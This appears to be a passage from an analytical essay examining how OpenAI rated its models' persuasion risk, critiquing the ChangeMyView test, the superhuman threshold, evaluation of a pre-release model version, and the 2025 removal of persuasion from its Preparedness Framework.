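| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
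|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human writing or conversation, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a chat with a random person | It would help biased journalists, get-out-the-vote campaigns and scammers, much like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
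| High | Content about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a superhuman threat, useful for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI did not define "country-wide change agent", but it presumably meant someone like the leader of a national political movement. It called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them.

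The framework also includes a made-up scorecard for a model with Medium persuasion before mitigation. In one example test, researchers compare how much political articles written by the model and by people change readers' beliefs. In others, they check whether the model can get people to donate to charity, install a browser extension or enter their login details on a phishing site. These tests measure people's beliefs and actions, rather than ratings as the ChangeMyView test does.

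In the made-up results, the model's political articles change beliefs significantly more than human-written ones, and the model still gets a Medium rating. So OpenAI did not intend outperforming ordinary human writing to be enough for a High rating.

### The argument for Medium

In the December 2024 card for o1, OpenAI made an argument that we can set out in four steps:

1. The written arguments of o1 are about as persuasive as human writing on the same topics.
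2. None of the models scores above the 95th percentile, where OpenAI would see clear superhuman performance.
3. o1 does not outperform top human writers.
4. Therefore, o1 has a Medium persuasion risk and does not reach High.

The rating came from the Safety Advisory Group, a panel inside OpenAI. The group looks at "indicators", test results that OpenAI has matched to risk levels, and analyzes the data further if a result reaches or approaches a threshold. OpenAI did not give the thresholds for persuasion in the card, so readers can't tell what score would have indicated High risk, or how much weight the ChangeMyView test had relative to the other persuasion tests.

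The claim that o1 matches human writing is the best supported of the three premises. o1's score was well above parity with the human baseline, and the experiments on single messages found that text from GPT-4o shifts people's attitudes. A model could beat most forum replies and still fall short of a good op-ed. But Medium only requires a model to match typical human content, and the evidence is good enough to rule out Low.

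However, the difference between Low and Medium didn't affect whether OpenAI could release o1. That depended on whether o1 was below High, and the other two premises are much weaker support for that conclusion.

### The 95th-percentile mark

The 95th-percentile mark does not appear in the 2023 framework. OpenAI introduced it in the system cards and did not explain why it chose 95.

The superhuman mark also seems to belong to the wrong level. In the framework, OpenAI used the word "superhuman" to justify the threshold for Critical. A model reaches High if it is as persuasive as a country-wide change agent, who is human. A model could therefore be High without being superhuman, so a score below the superhuman mark doesn't rule out a High rating.

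It is also unclear what a change agent would score on this test. Such people persuade through their reputation, their organization and years of repetition, and an anonymous forum comment uses none of these. A gifted national campaigner might score 70%, while a model that scored 96% by writing well-organized replies on minor topics might still be unable to swing an election. To connect the two scales, OpenAI would have had to test exceptional persuaders on the same task, or measure the models on something closer to what those persuaders do.

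The five-point scale could even have made the mark impossible to reach. A model whose replies all got a 5, the top grade, would only tie with human replies that also got a 5. If ties count as losses, no model can score above 95% when at least 5% of the human replies got a 5. If each tie counts as half a win, that threshold rises to 10%. In the invented ratings used above to illustrate ties, 10% of human replies got a 5, so a perfect model would score 90% under the first rule and exactly 95% under the second.

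OpenAI may have avoided this problem by averaging several grades for each reply, or its raters may have given very few 5s. But if the baseline replies had already changed minds, top grades were probably fairly common, and scores of 80–90% could have been close to the maximum. The absence of superhuman scores would then be weak evidence about the models' persuasiveness.

### Top human writers

OpenAI reported no comparison with top writers. The forum tracks which users have earned the most deltas, so OpenAI could have taken those users' replies, had the models answer the same posts, and asked the raters to grade both.

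Even if OpenAI is right that o1 "does not outperform" top writers, that doesn't establish that the risk is below High. A model reaches High by matching a country-wide change agent. If we treat top writers as a rough stand-in for change agents, a model that exactly matched them would be High without outperforming them. To rule out High, OpenAI needed to show that o1 was clearly worse than the best human persuaders.

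This doesn't mean that o1 deserved a High rating. The standard for High, a country-wide change agent, is demanding, and an average shift of about six points from a single GPT-4o message is not obviously close to it. But the ChangeMyView test gives little information about the boundary between Medium and High, which was the one that mattered for release.

### The version of o1 that OpenAI tested

The persuasion tests also used a slightly different model from the one OpenAI released. Mowshowitz noticed this only after drafting a review of the December card, because o1 had done worse than the older o1-preview on many of the dangerous-capability tests. He quotes an exchange in which the analyst Dylan Patel asked what OpenAI had done to make o1 worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version.

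Roon added that the tested version did not follow instructions as well, and that the released o1 was "better than the preview in every meaningful way". He wasn't sure why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better. The reasons given in the exchange for not updating the card were that fast progress meant writing more and more cards, and that the tests exist to certify that models are not dangerous rather than to show off their abilities.

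This is not a very good defense. If a test is meant to certify that a model is safe to release, it is especially important that the tested model be at least as capable as the released one. Mowshowitz also complained that the card did not cover o1 pro, a stronger version of o1 that OpenAI was selling.

The problem is probably small for persuasion. A model doesn't need to be especially good at following instructions to write a reply to a forum post, and OpenAI judged that its later changes to the model were minor. If the tested version scored 88%, then under the bell-curve model the released version's replies would have had to be about two thirds of a standard deviation better to reach 95%, which would be a surprisingly large gain from some final training.

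Mowshowitz was also less suspicious of the persuasion results than of the other results. He found it believable that o1 had made little progress in persuasion, and he did not expect it to be dangerously persuasive. He would have been surprised if o1 had deserved a High rating in any category. His main worry was that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to give a Medium rating to a future model that deserved High.

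### Why a lower bound cannot rule out High

OpenAI acknowledged in the December card that its results are a lower bound on the risk, because better prompts, extra training or longer interactions could bring out abilities that its tests missed. It gave an example relevant to persuasion, that people who use a model repeatedly over weeks or months might be affected in ways that a short test with human raters doesn't capture.

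A result from one test setup is a lower bound on how well a model can persuade. If the model persuades as well as a typical person in that test, the risk is at least Medium. But to show that the risk is below High, OpenAI would need evidence about the most the model can do, and one setup doesn't provide that.

Changing the setup could raise a score past the superhuman mark with no change to the model. If a model that scores 80% wrote four replies to each post instead of one, and someone picked the reply that the raters would like best, the score would rise to about 97% under the bell-curve model. If half of the variation in ratings comes from the raters and not from the replies, choosing the best-written of the four would still raise the score to about 93%. The real gain would be smaller, because nobody can predict perfectly which reply raters will prefer and because some of the variation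 comes from the posts. Still, a propagandist could easily do this, and the Zurich researchers did something similar when they picked one reply out of 16 drafts.

OpenAI wrote that it used custom training, prompting and other techniques to get the best performance out of its models "where relevant". Its description of the ChangeMyView test mentions only prompting.

No test can give a strict upper bound on a model's persuasiveness, since someone might always find a better technique. A developer can try hard to find the best technique and set the threshold for action low enough to leave a margin for what it missed. OpenAI may have left such a margin, but outsiders can't check because it hasn't published a threshold for High.

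### Paid human persuaders

A later study, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who could earn a bonus for persuading successfully. Participants took an online quiz while chatting with either the model or a human, who tried to steer them toward a right or a wrong answer. They chose the answer the model promoted about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for the human persuaders. The model was more persuasive whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one.

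Many comparisons give the human persuaders little reason to try, and the bonus addresses that weakness. But the researchers did not select the persuaders for skill, and it is easier to change someone's answer to a quiz question than their view on abortion.

The study also used a different model and task from OpenAI's, so it doesn't give o1 a new score, and it doesn't test the claim about top human writers.

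Even an AI that beat skilled persuaders would be hard to place in the 2023 levels. OpenAI compared a Medium model to a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce. An AI that beat professional canvassers would be more like a large, cheap and highly skilled one, which is more than Medium describes. Yet no single canvasser is a country-wide change agent, and a test of individual replies can't show whether an AI holding thousands of conversations at once would be one.

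### A Medium rating without human readers

Two days after OpenAI wrote in the deep research card that it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion, it released GPT-4.5. The persuasion section of the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) had no ChangeMyView test. OpenAI explained that real-world risk depends not only on how persuasive the writing is, but also on how someone personalizes it, distributes it at scale and presents it to people over time. The influence operations it had detected on its platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

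These are good reasons to doubt that grades for single replies are enough to determine a risk level. But the tests that remained in the card don't measure those factors either. OpenAI based GPT-4.5's Medium rating on MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, the two games in which the target is GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of the MakeMePay conversations, the highest share of any model, partly by asking for as little as two or three dollars out of $100. Deep research collected more money overall than GPT-4.5. In MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time, while deep research succeeded 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o. Deep research therefore looks more manipulative in MakeMePay than in MakeMeSay, and neither game measures how a human target would respond.

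OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the same Medium rating as o1, although GPT-4.5's system card included no evidence from human readers. This suggests that a Medium rating did not depend much on the ChangeMyView score.

### Persuasion leaves the framework

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it would instead deal with persuasion through limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

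Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but it did not specify which ones it fails. It added that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and mentioned its support for standards and state laws on labeling the origin of AI content.

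Measurability is a more likely reason for the change than the size of the harm. The new version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is close to the 2023 definition of catastrophic risk, under which persuasion was on the list. What OpenAI had written in February also suggests that measurability was the reason. But the new framework has "research categories" for risks that OpenAI can't yet measure rigorously, and persuasion isn't one of those either.

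OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational role in its work. That is a little hard to reconcile with the December card, in which OpenAI reported strengthening its safeguards after persuasion rose to Medium, including by training o1 to refuse political persuasion tasks.

The removal drew mixed reactions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that social measures might cope with Medium persuasion but not with a model able to convince almost anyone of anything. He suspected that persuasion had failed the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, which he thought was a mistake. People persuaded by an AI may not want to undo the effect, so the harm could be hard to reverse even if it builds up slowly.

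Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other views in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous for children or in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their policies just as their systems were getting closer to posing them.

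An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found the change reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than a chemical attack or a cyberattack, so terms of service are an acceptable way to handle it.

He has a point about the tests, since OpenAI's results could not separate Medium from High, but that is also a reason to build better tests. OpenAI can ban political campaigns from using its models and investigate accounts that break the rule, and both measures probably help with the misuse it already knows about. Neither would show, before release, that a new model was much more persuasive than the last.
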